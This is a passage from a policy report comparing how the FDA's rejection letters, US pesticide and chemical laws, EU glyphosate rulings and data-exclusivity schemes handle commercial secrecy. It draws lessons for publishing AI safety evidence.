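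*CRLs Today, (Potential) Lawsuits Tomorrow* (Dickos, Butler and Wicks, 2025) examines the redactions in the rejection letters FDA published. FDA routinely redacted descriptions of manufacturing problems but left in most criticism of trials and statistics, which companies may regard as equally sensitive while a drug is unapproved. It also redacted the names of the officials who signed the letters, citing the exemption for business secrets. An official's name is not a company's secret, so this was the wrong exemption even if FDA wanted to protect its staff.

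FDA had not issued a formal notice or asked for public comment on the change. Capricor Therapeutics, whose cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy was among the 89, complained that it had received no warning and that the agency had misread its data.

### The petition of April 2026

On 20 April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling filed a citizen petition, a formal request that anyone can make to FDA, on behalf of a drug company it did not name. It asked the agency to give companies notice before publishing a letter, and argued that FDA should stop publishing altogether. Dickos and Butler (2026) set out the legal case in *CRL Release Update*:

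- Publication breaks FDA's own regulations, the Freedom of Information Act and the Trade Secrets Act.
- The change was "arbitrary and capricious", the ground on which American courts strike down badly reasoned agency decisions, because FDA neither admitted that it was changing its position nor considered companies that had relied on the old one.
- Releasing a trade secret would amount to taking private property in breach of the Constitution, although Covington did not claim that FDA had yet released one.

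Covington had also checked the 127 published letters about unapproved drugs. Fierce Pharma's *FDA citizen petition calls on agency to tighten up CRL disclosure practices* reports that in at least 61 cases the rejection had not been public, and in at least 36 nobody had disclosed the application either. These 36 cases are the petition's strongest evidence because, while FDA can argue about what counts as a commercial secret, its regulation plainly forbids revealing an undisclosed application. Good policy reasons do not allow an agency to ignore a regulation it hasn't yet changed.

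The petition's examples of poor redaction are less persuasive. Covington said that FDA had left substantive criticism unredacted in almost half of the letters, and "highly competitively sensitive" clinical details in four. One example was a letter to Stealth BioTherapeutics about elamipretide, a drug for a very rare genetic disorder called Barth syndrome. Covington objected that readers could see FDA's concerns about the trial's p-values, its choice of outcomes and possible bias in a second study. The p-values were 0.97 and 0.89; a p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug did nothing. Good Science Project's *FDA and Improved Transparency* replies that everyone with basic statistical training knows such figures mean failure, and that no company can own that knowledge.

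This reply overlooks that the p-values were results from the company's own trial, not general knowledge. The same article gives a better answer, which is that FDA had already posted more than 200 pages about the drug before a public advisory meeting. Nobody has explained what the ten-page letter added. One reader raised a harder case in the comments. If a drug works in a new way and FDA's view of a particular biological measurement isn't yet in the scientific literature, a rival could save years by reading that view.

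Covington's main policy argument is that a rejection letter gives competitors a "roadmap" to approval without the expense of trial and error. Kroetsch (2026) observes in *Who Owns the FDA's Thinking?* that FDA publishes the letters for almost exactly this reason, so that developers stop repeating each other's mistakes. In his view, the useful part of a letter is the agency's reasoning, which does not belong to the company. He adds that the trial and error consists largely of experiments on human volunteers, who have an interest in researchers not repeating failed designs.

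Kroetsch concedes that the law may favour Covington here. FDA sets much of its policy through decisions on individual applications, so its reasoning is hard to separate from the confidential evidence it discusses. The 737 MAX ruling also supports Covington's position, because it exempted from disclosure regulators' comments that would reveal a company's submission. If this rule applies to AI, developers will be able to keep much of a regulator's assessment of their safety evidence secret, unless lawmakers decide otherwise.

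### Investors and academics who favour release

Investors have been the most enthusiastic about the letters' publication. Ritu Baral, an analyst at the bank TD Cowen, told BioSpace that their response had been "unanimously positive". She described a company that used to insist it needed more clarity from the FDA about a rejection, but the letter and meeting minutes she later obtained showed that the agency's position had been clear throughout. In February 2026, Disc Medicine published its rejection letter when it announced the rejection, and its chief executive welcomed the new standard of openness.

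Baral believes companies now disclose more about their rejections, but she hadn't seen a formal analysis. Someone outside FDA could now repeat the 2015 comparison on the newer letters. Shareholders can now compare a company's statement with the letter, as Debevoise warned its clients in *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026), so fear of lawsuits gives companies a reason to be more accurate. Other lawyers say publication could also make companies more guarded with FDA.

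Academics had argued for years that publishing rejection letters would serve public health. In *Reviving the FDA's Authority*, Herder (2018) found it puzzling that FDA's plans for greater openness left out these letters when company statements omitted matters as serious as higher mortality. In 2026 Gabriela Lenarczyk of the University of Copenhagen and colleagues compared the American and European systems in the Journal of Law and the Biosciences. They found that FDA's letters are more detailed but raw, whereas the European agency usually publishes a readable account of why it refused a medicine or what it thought of one that the company withdrew (Craven 2026, *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters*). They propose that FDA set a publication deadline and redaction standards, and write a short neutral summary whenever redactions make a letter unreadable.

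### The pause, the resumption and the planned rule

FDA stopped posting new rejection letters after one dated 22 April 2026, but the health department did not confirm the pause until 8 July, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters*. Officials have never clearly explained the pause. Makary left in May, after it had begun, so the petition seems a likelier cause than his departure. FDA posted 14 more letters on 10 July, though BioCentury's *FDA resumes CRL releases, citing ‘commitment to transparency’* (2026) counted 16. The department then announced that the pause was over and that FDA had strengthened its redaction process.

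Meanwhile FDA was trying to strengthen its legal basis for publishing the letters. In April Makary had asked Congress for explicit authority to release information from them. The government also announced a rule that would end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential, and BioCentury's *FDA to shore up legal basis for CRL disclosures* (2026) gave October as the date for the proposal. The rule would cover the 36 undisclosed applications but, as Dickos pointed out to BioSpace, might not settle what FDA may reveal about an application's contents. Federal statutes also protect commercial secrets whatever FDA's regulations say, so an act of Congress would be a safer basis.

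On 2 October, FDA again committed itself to openness about rejections and repeated the 85% figure in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026). Its reply to the petition was due on 17 October. At the end of that month, Josh Morrison, who runs the advocacy group 1Day Sooner, still argued in Life Science Leader that publication would probably not last unless FDA settled its legal status. On 12 November, Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the releases seemed to have stopped again.

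Investors may get some protection even if rejection letters are not published. On 31 August FDA agreed to share information with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what listed companies tell investors. Legal 500's *SEC And FDA Formalize Information-Sharing Partnership* (2026) explains that the SEC can use confidential FDA records to check company statements, and that FDA can refer suspected violations. AI developers with listed shares could face similar checks. These checks do not help patients, doctors or rival researchers, who still cannot read the letters.

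### Notice before publication

FDA's regulations, like the 1987 executive order, give a company notice and time to sue before the agency releases the company's documents to a requester. FDA skipped this step when it published letters on its own initiative, so companies had more say over the release of a letter to a single journalist than over its publication to everyone.

The petition asked FDA to extend the procedure to all rejection letters. Companies would get 10 days to object, and FDA would have to explain in writing why it was overruling them, according to BioSpace's *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA’s trove of rejection letters*. Jungman said that Makary's FDA had "solved this staffing problem" by not letting companies respond. That was quick, but it meant the companies, which best knew what was secret, could not check the agency's redactions, and it made it easy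 for opponents to complain that the process was unfair.

Kroetsch worries that companies would use the procedure to fight hardest over the most useful passages. They probably would, and the disputes could end up in court. European experience suggests this is manageable if the regulator has the final word and demands a reason for each redaction. Lenarczyk recommends much the same for FDA, with companies identifying the exact page and line. If FDA also copied the European practice of publishing everything except the disputed passages while a court considers them, a single objection could not delay a whole letter. Notice does take staff time, which an agency that promises to publish within days has to plan for. Dickos and Butler doubt Covington's claim that notice would reduce FDA's work.

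Advance notice can also catch mistakes unrelated to secrecy. In November 2026 FDA rejected Capricor's therapy a second time and publicly alleged serious problems with the integrity of its trial data, which the company denies. FDA also said it had sent Capricor a separate letter giving it a chance to respond. Capricor's chief executive said that the company had received no such letter and that FDA, when asked, admitted including the passage in error, according to BioSpace's *Capricor CEO vows to ‘keep going’ after second rejection*. Capricor would have spotted the mistake immediately if it had seen a draft.

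## Pesticides and industrial chemicals: limiting secrecy claims

FDA has been redacting rejection letters without a statute that says which parts are secret. In 1978, Congress listed which pesticide information the public may read and which the manufacturer may keep secret. For industrial chemicals, Congress let companies make most of those choices until 2016, and nearly all of them chose to keep information secret.

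### What the pesticide statute opens and what it closes

Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), a company must register a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling it, and must submit studies to support its application. The 1947 act did not mention public access to the studies, and the Agriculture Department, which ran the program until 1970, kept them confidential. In 1972 Congress banned the release of trade secrets but did not define them. EPA read the ban as covering only formulas and manufacturing processes. Companies sued, and several courts held that toxicity studies could also be trade secrets, so EPA could not publish much of the data behind its decisions.

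The 1978 amendments ended that argument by sorting information according to its content. Section 10 of the act, printed in the U.S. Code's *Protection of trade secrets and other information*, opens to the public all information about the "objectives, methodology, results, or significance" of any test on a registered pesticide, along with anything about its effects on living things or its behaviour in the environment. It then closes a short list of things:

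- manufacturing and quality control processes
- methods for detecting or measuring inert ingredients, the deliberately added substances, such as solvents, that do not themselves act on the pest
- the identity and percentage of those inert ingredients

EPA can release even these if it finds that people or the environment would otherwise face an unreasonable risk. It must normally give the company 30 days' notice, which leaves time to sue.

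A company therefore gains nothing by showing that a rat study is commercially valuable or that it has always kept the study private, although under *Argus Leader* showing the latter would almost be enough to win the case.

The statute works partly because EPA dictates how studies are laid out. According to EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual*, a company must move confidential passages into an attachment at the back of each study and put a standard confidentiality statement on page 2. An AI regulator could require the same of developers.

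The right of access covers only pesticides that EPA has registered, now or in the past, so outsiders can't use it to read the studies on a new product while EPA is still deciding whether to register it.

### Access for citizens but not for competitors

Rivals also want to read safety studies, as the European Medicines Agency's request figures showed. Section 10(g) of FIFRA forbids EPA to knowingly give a company's data to anyone working for a business that makes or sells pesticides outside the United States, unless the company agrees. Congress was worried that a rival could use the studies to get its own product approved by a foreign regulator. Inside the United States, separate rules on exclusive use and compensation cover rivals who want to rely on the data.

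Anyone who wants to inspect the data must sign an affirmation that they are not seeking it for such a business and will not deliver it to one, deliberately or through negligence. A false affirmation is a federal crime. EPA keeps a record of who has seen the data and tells the company their names and affiliations. The European agency leaves enforcement to the drug companies.

Despite the bar on disclosure to multinational producers, the manual says their representatives may see abstracts, or read the full data without copying them. The affirmation seems to prevent a scientist from posting a complete study online, because that would give it to every multinational producer, but it does not stop her from publishing her own analysis. Readers get access one at a time and the company learns who they are, which may deter some of them.

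For AI evidence, requiring an affirmation would be a sensible way to deal with commercial secrecy. It would do little to prevent misuse, since someone planning an attack would be willing to sign a false one.

### Monsanto and the takings question

Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million developing the health, safety and environmental data it had given the government. It challenged the 1978 amendments under the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. A trial judge in Missouri agreed and barred EPA from applying the new provisions. He saw little point in letting the public read the studies when EPA had already checked the product and approved its label.

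The case reached the justices as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984), named after EPA's administrator. They agreed with Monsanto that a trade secret is property, at least where state law treats it as such, and that publication destroys it, because its value lies in other people not having it. But whether publication is a *taking* depended mostly on what the company could reasonably have expected when it handed the data over, and that changed with the law:

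- Before 22 October 1972 the act made no promise of secrecy, so publishing data from that period took nothing.
- From then until 30 September 1978 the act expressly promised to protect material that the company had marked as a trade secret and EPA accepted as one. Publishing it would break that promise, and could be a taking.
- From 1 October 1978 the act warned companies that EPA could publish their safety data. A company that submitted data anyway, in order to sell its pesticide, had no claim.

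Even for the middle period, Monsanto could not stop EPA from publishing and could only seek compensation afterwards. The Court also disagreed with the trial judge about the usefulness of disclosure, saying it could be an effective check on EPA's decisions and could help people judge risks specific to their own use of a product.

Justice O'Connor dissented on the oldest data. The Trade Secrets Act had protected such material long before 1972, and she thought a well-advised company was entitled to rely on that criminal statute even though it was separate from the pesticide law. Her argument is a good one, and the majority answered it with a single sentence saying that pesticides had long been a matter of public concern.

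An AI developer that gives evidence to a government tester under a confidentiality agreement is probably in the position Monsanto was in between 1972 and 1978. If a later law ordered the tester to publish that evidence, the government might have to compensate the developer. Telling developers before they submit evidence that it could be published would cost the government much less.

Advance warning may not always be enough to protect a disclosure law. The 1984 *Monsanto* ruling also depended on the company receiving the right to sell a pesticide in return, and on the disclosure condition being rationally related to a legitimate government interest. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required cigarette makers to submit each brand's ingredients for possible publication, although the law had given them plenty of warning. In *Horne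 v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a benefit that the government could exchange for a share of the crop. It distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous substances and information on their hazards. An AI regulator would want its disclosure law to resemble the pesticide law, and AI companies have begun to bring constitutional claims against state laws.

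Disclosure doesn't seem to have driven Monsanto out of the business. The Court noted that the company kept expanding its research and submitting data after 1978.

### Industrial chemicals before 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) covers most other chemicals, including solvents, dyes and plastics additives. A company must notify EPA before it makes a new chemical. GAO testified in 2009 that about 95% of these notices contained some information claimed as confidential, so the public could read few of them in full.

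EPA could challenge a confidentiality claim, but it told GAO in 2005 that it lacked the resources to challenge large numbers of them. Companies generally didn't have to justify a claim when they made it, and claims never expired, so companies had no reason not to make them. State environmental agencies were among those who wanted the information, for example to warn emergency crews about highly toxic substances at a plant.

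The 1976 act said that health and safety studies were not confidential, but companies could comply and still withhold the useful part by releasing a toxicity study without the chemical's name. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an advocacy group, campaigned against this practice. EDF (2010) reported EPA's announcement that, from August 2010, it would review any claim to hide a chemical's name in such a study as soon as a company submitted the claim, and would normally reject it.

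### Justification and review after the 2016 reform

The Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act, signed on 22 June 2016, made secrecy claims harder to make and set them to expire. A company must now state that it has taken reasonable measures to protect the information, that no other federal law requires its disclosure, that disclosure would probably cause substantial harm to its competitive position, and that rivals could not readily discover the information by reverse engineering. For most information, it must also give reasons for the claim. The act added a harm test to chemicals law three years before the Supreme Court removed the one in the Freedom of Information Act.

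EPA must decide secrecy claims within 90 days. It must review every claim to hide the name of a chemical already on the market, and at least a quarter of the other claims that need a justification. Claims for some kinds of information, such as process details, customers' names and production volumes, need no justification. Health and safety studies are not protected, except for details that would reveal a manufacturing process or the proportions of a mixture.

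In 2019 the D.C. Circuit sent part of an EPA rule back because the agency had stopped asking companies about reverse engineering. In June 2023 EPA issued a general rule on confidentiality claims under the Toxic Substances Control Act. It requires companies to file claims electronically, answer a standard set of questions at the time of filing, and supply a generic name for any chemical whose real name they want to hide. Companies can still black out details that the rule does not count as part of a health and safety study, including internal product codes, the names of laboratory staff and marketing plans.

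EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* covers cases that the agency received between June 2016 and April 2025. EPA had reached a final decision in 10,693 of them. It approved every claim it reviewed in 6,483 cases, denied them all in 3,042, and approved some and denied others in 1,168. Companies lost at least part of the secrecy they had claimed in about 39% of decided cases, and they withdrew all their claims in another 573 cases. Companies had justified these claims, or were supposed to have. Under the old system, nearly all of the claims would have stood. Some denials may reflect poor paperwork rather than information not worth protecting, and the totals don't separate the two.

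EPA listed 17,364 cases as still under review, far more than it had decided in almost nine years. These figures are rough, because EPA's categories add up to about 35,000 cases but it gives a total of 25,027. It published its first decisions three and a half years after the reform, according to EDF, and was also late in assigning the identifiers that let readers connect documents about the same unnamed chemical. A separate review of the names on its confidential list of chemicals in use was due in February 2024, but EPA extended the deadline by two years.

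Environmental groups say EPA still withholds studies it has no right to keep secret. Five of them sued in 2020 after they requested the public files on hundreds of new chemicals and received files with documents missing or, in their view, far too much blacked out. In December 2025 the court ordered EPA to give them 84 complete notices under a protective order, which limits who may see them. Mondaq's *Keeping Secrets Under TSCA Has Never Been Easy*, written from the industry's side, objects that the parties negotiated the order without the companies whose secrets were in the notices. The objection is fair and resembles Capricor's complaint about FDA, though here the secrets went to opposing parties in a lawsuit, not to the public.

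### The first claims expire

Most claims made since the reform last ten years, so the first expired on 22 June 2026. EPA must warn companies 60 days before their claims expire, and it published its first list on 23 April, exactly 60 days ahead. The list contained 293 claims due to expire by the end of July, according to National Law Review's *Are Your TSCA Confidentiality Claims Expiring Soon?* (2026). Steptoe's *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation* (2026) reports that EPA expects the process to affect several thousand submissions by the end of 2027.

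A company that wants up to ten more years of confidentiality must apply at least 30 days before the expiry date. If it misses the deadline, EPA may publish the information without notifying the company again. If EPA is late, the information stays secret. EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026) explains that the agency will not release anything until it has given proper notice and finished any review. A backlog can therefore prolong secrecy, and National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes EPA as falling further behind on its deadlines under the act in general, with cuts to its funding under discussion.

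EPA must examine every extension request. But unless the request concerns a chemical's name, the company may refer back to the justification it gave ten years earlier. That seems to miss the purpose of an expiry date, which is to find out whether the secret still has value.

Claims to keep a chemical's name secret follow a different rule. Each chemical has a single expiry date, ten years after the first approved claim by *any* company, according to EPA's *CBI Claim Expiration*. A firm that first filed in 2024 could lose its protection in 2026 if another company's claim was approved in 2016. If nobody renews, the name moves to the public inventory and no company can claim it as a secret again (Arnold & Porter, *You Snooze, You Might Lose*, 2026). Claims for details that need no justification, including processes and production volumes, never expire.

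EPA lists the claims that came up for expiry but not how many companies let them lapse, so its lists can't show how much information the expiry rule has made public. The rule may mainly affect claims that companies forget or no longer care about. Ten years would be much too long for AI evidence, but requiring companies to act to keep information secret, rather than requiring the regulator to act to release it, would work well if the regulator kept to its deadlines.

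### The glyphosate rulings

In the European Union, citizens won access to pesticide studies through environmental law. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate, the most widely used weedkiller in the world, as probably carcinogenic to humans. That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses pesticides for the EU, concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in humans. The agencies disagreed partly because EFSA had used companies' unpublished studies and the cancer agency had not. Because those studies were unpublished, outsiders could not check whether they justified EFSA's conclusion.

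Four Green members of the European Parliament, including Heidi Hautala, asked for the cancer studies. EFSA gave them raw data but withheld the sections on experimental conditions and methods and the discussion of the results, citing the companies' commercial interests. Christopher Portier, a statistician who had advised the cancer agency and later worked for lawyers suing Monsanto, analysed the raw data and wrote to the Commission in 2017 that he had found eight significant increases in tumours that the regulators had overlooked. The regulators rejected his analysis. EFSA had meanwhile refused a private requester, Anthony Tweedale, access to parts of two toxicity studies it had used to set the safe daily intake.

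On 7 March 2019 the General Court ruled against EFSA in both cases, *Tweedale* (T-716/14) and *Hautala* (T-329/17). A 2006 regulation, which applies an international treaty on environmental information to the EU institutions, deems an overriding public interest in disclosure to exist where information "relates to emissions into the environment". The cases therefore depended on whether the requested information met that description, and the judges did not have to weigh commercial harm against the public interest.

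EFSA argued that its studies were about laboratory rats and the hazards of a substance, not about what farmers actually release. The court replied that the emissions were not hypothetical, because people spray weedkiller on fields, and that the public was entitled to know their longer-term consequences as well as their quantity. Studies of whether glyphosate causes cancer therefore counted as information about emissions. However, the Court of Justice had held in 2016 that a document does not qualify merely because it has some link to emissions. The rule also doesn't override the exception for investigations, which the Commission relied on in the case of X's risk report.

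EU access law presumes an overriding public interest in disclosing information on emissions into the environment. This is a rare case in which the public interest reliably prevails, because legislators decided the balance in advance. An AI model's outputs would not count as such emissions, so a requester seeking its test results would still have to persuade an institution that the public interest was overriding, unless lawmakers wrote a similar presumption for AI.

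### Publication before the decision: Regulation 2019/1381

The glyphosate dispute also changed the legislation. More than a million people signed a citizens' initiative calling for a ban. The Commission did not propose one, but it promised to make the assessments more open. This led to Regulation 2019/1381, which has applied since 27 March 2021 and covers pesticides and other products that EFSA assesses, such as food additives and genetically modified crops.

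EFSA now publishes the studies in an application and invites comments on them once the application has been accepted as valid, well before it reaches a conclusion. The medicines agency waits for the final decision, and disclosure under FIFRA also comes later than EFSA's. Outsiders can therefore point out a badly designed study in time to affect EFSA's conclusion. The drawback is that rivals find out sooner what a company is working on, although the regulation leaves intellectual property rights and data exclusivity in place.

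The regulation also sets a closed list of what a company may ask EFSA to withhold. The general list covers the manufacturing process, commercial links between the applicant and its producers or importers, information about sourcing, market share or business strategy, and the exact composition of the product. Pesticide law adds a few items, such as impurities. The company must show that publication could significantly harm its interests, and it can't keep process or composition details secret if they are relevant to safety. EFSA publishes the company's non-confidential version straight away and then has ten weeks to rule on the requests, so a dispute over one passage doesn't hold up the rest. EFSA may release even protected information if people's health requires urgent action.

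Publication has not settled the argument over glyphosate. Scientists still disagreed about the evidence when the Commission renewed its approval for ten years in November 2023. The regulation's notification rule may matter more in the long run. Companies and laboratories must notify EFSA of a study when they commission it, and an application that leaves out a notified study without a good reason is invalid. Publishing a file helps outsiders only if it includes the unfavourable studies, and EFSA can now use the notifications to check for missing ones.

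## Exclusive rights over test data as an alternative to secrecy

Under a protection called data exclusivity, rivals can't freely use a pesticide company's toxicity studies to register a competing product for some years, so publishing the studies does the company less harm. This protection matters because regulators approve copies based on other companies' evidence. The maker of a generic drug shows that its pill contains the same substance as the original and that the body absorbs it in the same way, and the regulator relies on the original company's trials for everything else. If copies could be sold immediately, the first company would pay for the trials and its rivals would share the benefit, so it would have a good reason to want the trials kept secret.

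Under data exclusivity, the regulator refuses for a fixed period to approve any application that relies on the original company's tests without that company's permission. Rivals can still read the tests, criticise them or run their own. The rule is easy to enforce because a rival has to show the regulator what evidence its application relies on.

### Terms for medicines, pesticides and chemicals

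Article 39.3 of TRIPS, the trade agreement that EMA cited when it refused the Danish researchers' request, sets the international minimum for protecting test data. It covers undisclosed data that governments require before approving drugs or farm chemicals with new active ingredients. Governments must protect this data against "unfair commercial use". They must also keep it from being disclosed, unless disclosure is necessary to protect the public or they have taken steps to prevent unfair commercial use. The second exception lets a government publish the data if it stops rivals from exploiting it. Summaries often leave this exception out. *The promise and pitfalls of data exclusivity* (Schmidt, 2014), for example, describes the article as a requirement to keep the data secret.

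Article 39.3 of TRIPS sets no period of protection, and governments disagree about whether it requires exclusivity or only forbids dishonest copying. The 1992 North American trade agreement specified a period of normally at least five years. The law professor Reichman calls the TRIPS provisions "softer" and describes how later trade agreements spread stricter protection to developing countries.

| Scheme | Period without reliance | What follows or extends it |
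|---|---|---|
| US drugs with a new active ingredient | 5 years from approval | Generic makers may apply after 4 years if they challenge a patent |
| US drugs with changes that needed new clinical trials | 3 years, for the change only | |
| US biological medicines | 12 years from approval | Makers of biosimilars may apply after 4 years |
| EU medicines, current rules | 8 years | 2 years in which copies may not be sold, plus 1 for an important new use |
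| EU medicines, reformed rules | 8 years | 1 year in which copies may not be sold, plus up to 2 more on conditions |
| US pesticides | 10 years from registration | Paid use until 15 years after the data were submitted |
| EU chemicals | No fixed ban | Paid use until 12 years after the data were submitted |

The Council adopted a reform of the EU's rules for medicines on 28 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *A New Era For EU Pharma* (2026), and the European Parliament approved it on 25 November. The main changes are expected to apply from 2028 at the earliest, according to Mondaq's *The EU Pharma Package* (2026).

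The reform makes companies earn part of their protection. Mondaq's *Final Text Of The Reform To The EU Regulatory Framework* (2026) explains that a company can gain a year by treating an unmet medical need, or by comparing a new drug with existing treatments, provided it also runs trials in several EU countries or applies in the EU early. Another year is available for a new use with a significant clinical benefit. The cap is eleven years, but a company that develops a priority antibiotic can receive a voucher for one more year to use on another medicine. The Council of the EU (2025) says companies can't use the voucher on products with annual sales above €490 million. The extra year for comparative trials rewards companies for evidence that they would often rather not produce.

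EMA publishes trial reports long before a medicine's eight years of data exclusivity end. ABC Color's *El PE aprueba hasta doce años de exclusividad de las patentes* (2026) makes a common mistake when it says that other companies cannot access information about a medicine during that period.

REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, goes furthest towards sharing. Companies that make or import the same substance must register it jointly. A newcomer may not repeat an existing test on vertebrate animals and must ask the owner to share the study. If the two can't agree on a price, the European Chemicals Agency can let the newcomer refer to the study, and the owner can claim a share of the cost in a national court. The agency publishes test results online, but publication doesn't give anyone the right to use them in a registration.

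According to EPA's manual, a company can extend its ten years of exclusive rights under the American pesticide law by up to three years if it adds minor uses to the product. Studies produced by the government carry no exclusive rights, and applicants can cite them for free.

### What a follower pays for pesticide data

Suppose company A spends $24 million on studies of a new weedkiller and submits them in 2010, and EPA registers the product in 2012. Nobody can rely on the studies without A's permission until 2022, ten years after registration. From then until 2025, fifteen years after submission, another company can rely on them if it offers to pay. The paid period lasts three years rather than five because the two periods start on different dates.

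Company B applies in 2023 and company C in 2024. EPA can register both before anyone has agreed on a price. Suppose A expects 60% of future sales, B 30% and C 10%, and B will sell 6 million pounds of weedkiller a year and C 2 million. The table shows the cost each company would bear under three methods, ignoring inflation and interest.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $8m | $8m | $8m |
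| Shares of expected sales | $14.4m | $7.2m | $2.4m |
| Equal shares, plus 15 cents a pound to A for ten years | gains $4m | $17m | $11m |

Even an equal split can leave the companies with unequal shares. B arrives first, when only two companies are sharing the cost, and so would pay A $12 million. When C then pays A $8 million, A has borne only $4 million of the cost and B still $12 million. Because the law provides only for payment to the company that submitted the data, B needs a clause in its agreement with A that entitles it to a refund if another follower appears.

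If the companies can't agree within ninety days of the offer, either can demand binding arbitration. The statute gives the arbitrators no formula for setting compensation. Congress had originally asked for "reasonable compensation for producing the test data", with EPA settling disputes, but a senior EPA official told a House hearing in 1977, "We frankly don't know how to do it." Congress then deleted the phrase and handed the disputes to private arbitrators.

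The royalty in the table comes from the first award, in 1983. PPG had relied on Stauffer's studies to sell butylate, a corn herbicide whose patent had expired. The arbitrators ordered PPG to pay $1,465,000, half the cost of the studies, plus 15 cents on every pound it sold for ten years, because the studies had put PPG on the market about five years early. The royalty was worth roughly $14 million. *Determining Compensation for Subsequent Use of Test Data Under FIFRA* (Coil, 1986) argues that the award restored the barrier to competition that Congress had tried to remove, and that companies that rely on another's studies should pay only a share of the actual costs. Coil's reading of the congressional hearings is persuasive, but in *PPG Industries, Inc. v. Stauffer Chemical Co* (1986) the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to set the award aside on that ground, holding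 that Congress had left the choice of formula to the arbitrators.

Later cases produced different formulas. Drexel and Syngenta divided the cost of data on the weedkiller atrazine by market share, according to Taft's *Sixth Circuit Limits Contractual Recovery of FIFRA "Data Compensation" Costs* (2016). Griffin, which had cited 118 of Cheminova's studies on the insecticide malathion, also asked to divide costs by market share. The arbitrators instead split them almost equally, reasoning that both companies had the same opportunity to sell, and ordered Griffin to pay $13,264,090. The process took about eighteen months, with eleven days of hearings and sixteen witnesses. Griffin then argued that no court could enforce the result, but the judge in *Cheminova A/S v. Griffin L.L.C* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2002) disagreed. EPA can cancel the registration of a follower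 that doesn't pay, but she noted that by then Griffin had been selling malathion for more than three years.

### Delay, repeated tests and double protection

Critics mainly object that exclusivity keeps cheap copies off the market even when no patent does. In 2009 the US drug regulator gave one company three years of exclusivity for a small trial of colchicine, a very old gout remedy. The company raised the price from about nine cents a pill to nearly five dollars, and the regulator later ordered unapproved versions off the market. This was a bad deal for the public because the trial added little to what doctors already knew.

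The case for exclusivity is stronger for new substances. Senator Patrick Leahy, who helped to draft the pesticide compromise of 1978, defended its ten-year exclusivity period by arguing that it covered only new ingredients, which companies could generally patent for longer anyway. For medicines, Syed argues in the Yale Law Journal that the costly and valuable information is the trial results, not the molecule, and that revised exclusivity rules could protect those results without patents. That would replace the patent monopoly with another instead of adding to it, although existing laws mostly give companies both.

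Exclusivity can also cause tests to be repeated needlessly. As *The Protection of Pharmaceutical Test Data* (2006) points out, a generic maker without permission to use the original data must repeat the trials, including those on people, or wait for the period to end. Giving patients a placebo to prove again that a drug works is hard to justify, so generic makers normally wait. Paid use avoids the repetition, as does compulsory sharing on the European chemicals model, but neither guarantees that small companies can afford the data. The Justice Department warned Congress in 1977 that large companies could demand more compensation than smaller rivals could afford.

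The main criticism of exclusivity as an alternative to secrecy is that companies often get it without giving up confidentiality. *Avoiding the TRIPS Trap* (Ho, 2021) describes how American law generally treats trial data as the company's confidential property, which leaves companies free to publish selectively. The trade magazine *Pharmaceutical Executive* has defined data exclusivity as a right to prevent disclosure. *Knowledge Sharing as a Social Dilemma in Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Kim, 2016) finds that the role of secrecy is ambiguous once exclusivity protects a drug against generic copies.

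Companies have one good objection to replacing secrecy with exclusivity, because exclusivity applies only in the jurisdiction that grants it. TRIPS protects only *undisclosed* data, so a country without exclusivity could approve a copy based on published tests. The American bar on giving data to multinational producers and EMA's terms of use exist to prevent this. These restrictions are much narrower than secrecy but harder to enforce abroad.

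### Whether exclusivity would suit AI

Exclusivity works by limiting who can get a permit, and AI developers mostly don't need one. Neither the EU AI Act nor the laws in California and New York require a developer to obtain approval before releasing a general-purpose model, and Congress has not created a federal licence. China comes closest, since companies there must undergo a security assessment and then register public generative AI services before launching them.

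Even if permitted, AI developers would rarely want to rely on a rival's tests. A trial of a brand-name drug is evidence about its generic version because both contain the same molecule, but two developers' models are different products. If one model refuses to help a user grow a pathogen, the regulator can't infer that the other would also refuse, so it has to ask for separate tests.

The exception is a company that builds on someone else's model, for example by further training one whose weights are public. It might want to cite the original developer's test results. China already has a lighter procedure for apps that only call a registered model. Under a licensing law, companies that build on another developer's model could pay to use the original tests, as later applicants do for pesticides. The regulator would also need new safeguard tests, because further training can remove a model's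 protections.

The larger difficulty is that AI evidence can be useful to a rival outside the approval process. Trial reports are valuable mainly because they win approval, which may be one reason the EMA needed to redact so little of them. But a rival that learned about training methods from a developer's risk assessment could use them in its own laboratory, without filing an application that a regulator could refuse. Exclusivity over test data would therefore not replace trade secrets, which are a central way for firms to protect algorithms and AI (Buccafusco, 2025). Developers would still need to redact passages about methods.

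Exclusive rights also don't protect security-sensitive information, since an attacker who reads a working jailbreak can use it without a permit. If AI law followed EPA's rule on government studies, developers would have no exclusive rights over tests that a government institute ran on their models.

Nobody seems to have proposed data exclusivity for AI safety evidence. The nearest proposal is Price's (2015) more general suggestion, in *Regulating Secrecy*, that regulators of heavily regulated industries could require or invite companies to disclose more in return for exclusivity. Such an exchange would make sense for AI only after lawmakers had created a permit worth protecting.

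Cost-sharing could be useful sooner. When EPA demands additional studies on a pesticide already on the market, the companies that sell it can commission them jointly, and arbitrators can divide the cost if the companies disagree. Some AI tests would also serve several developers. To measure how much a model helps beginners with laboratory work, testers need a comparison group of beginners working without it. Developers who used the same tasks could jointly pay for one such group and publish its results, which would reveal nothing about any developer's model.

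## Self-driving cars: permit files and crash reports

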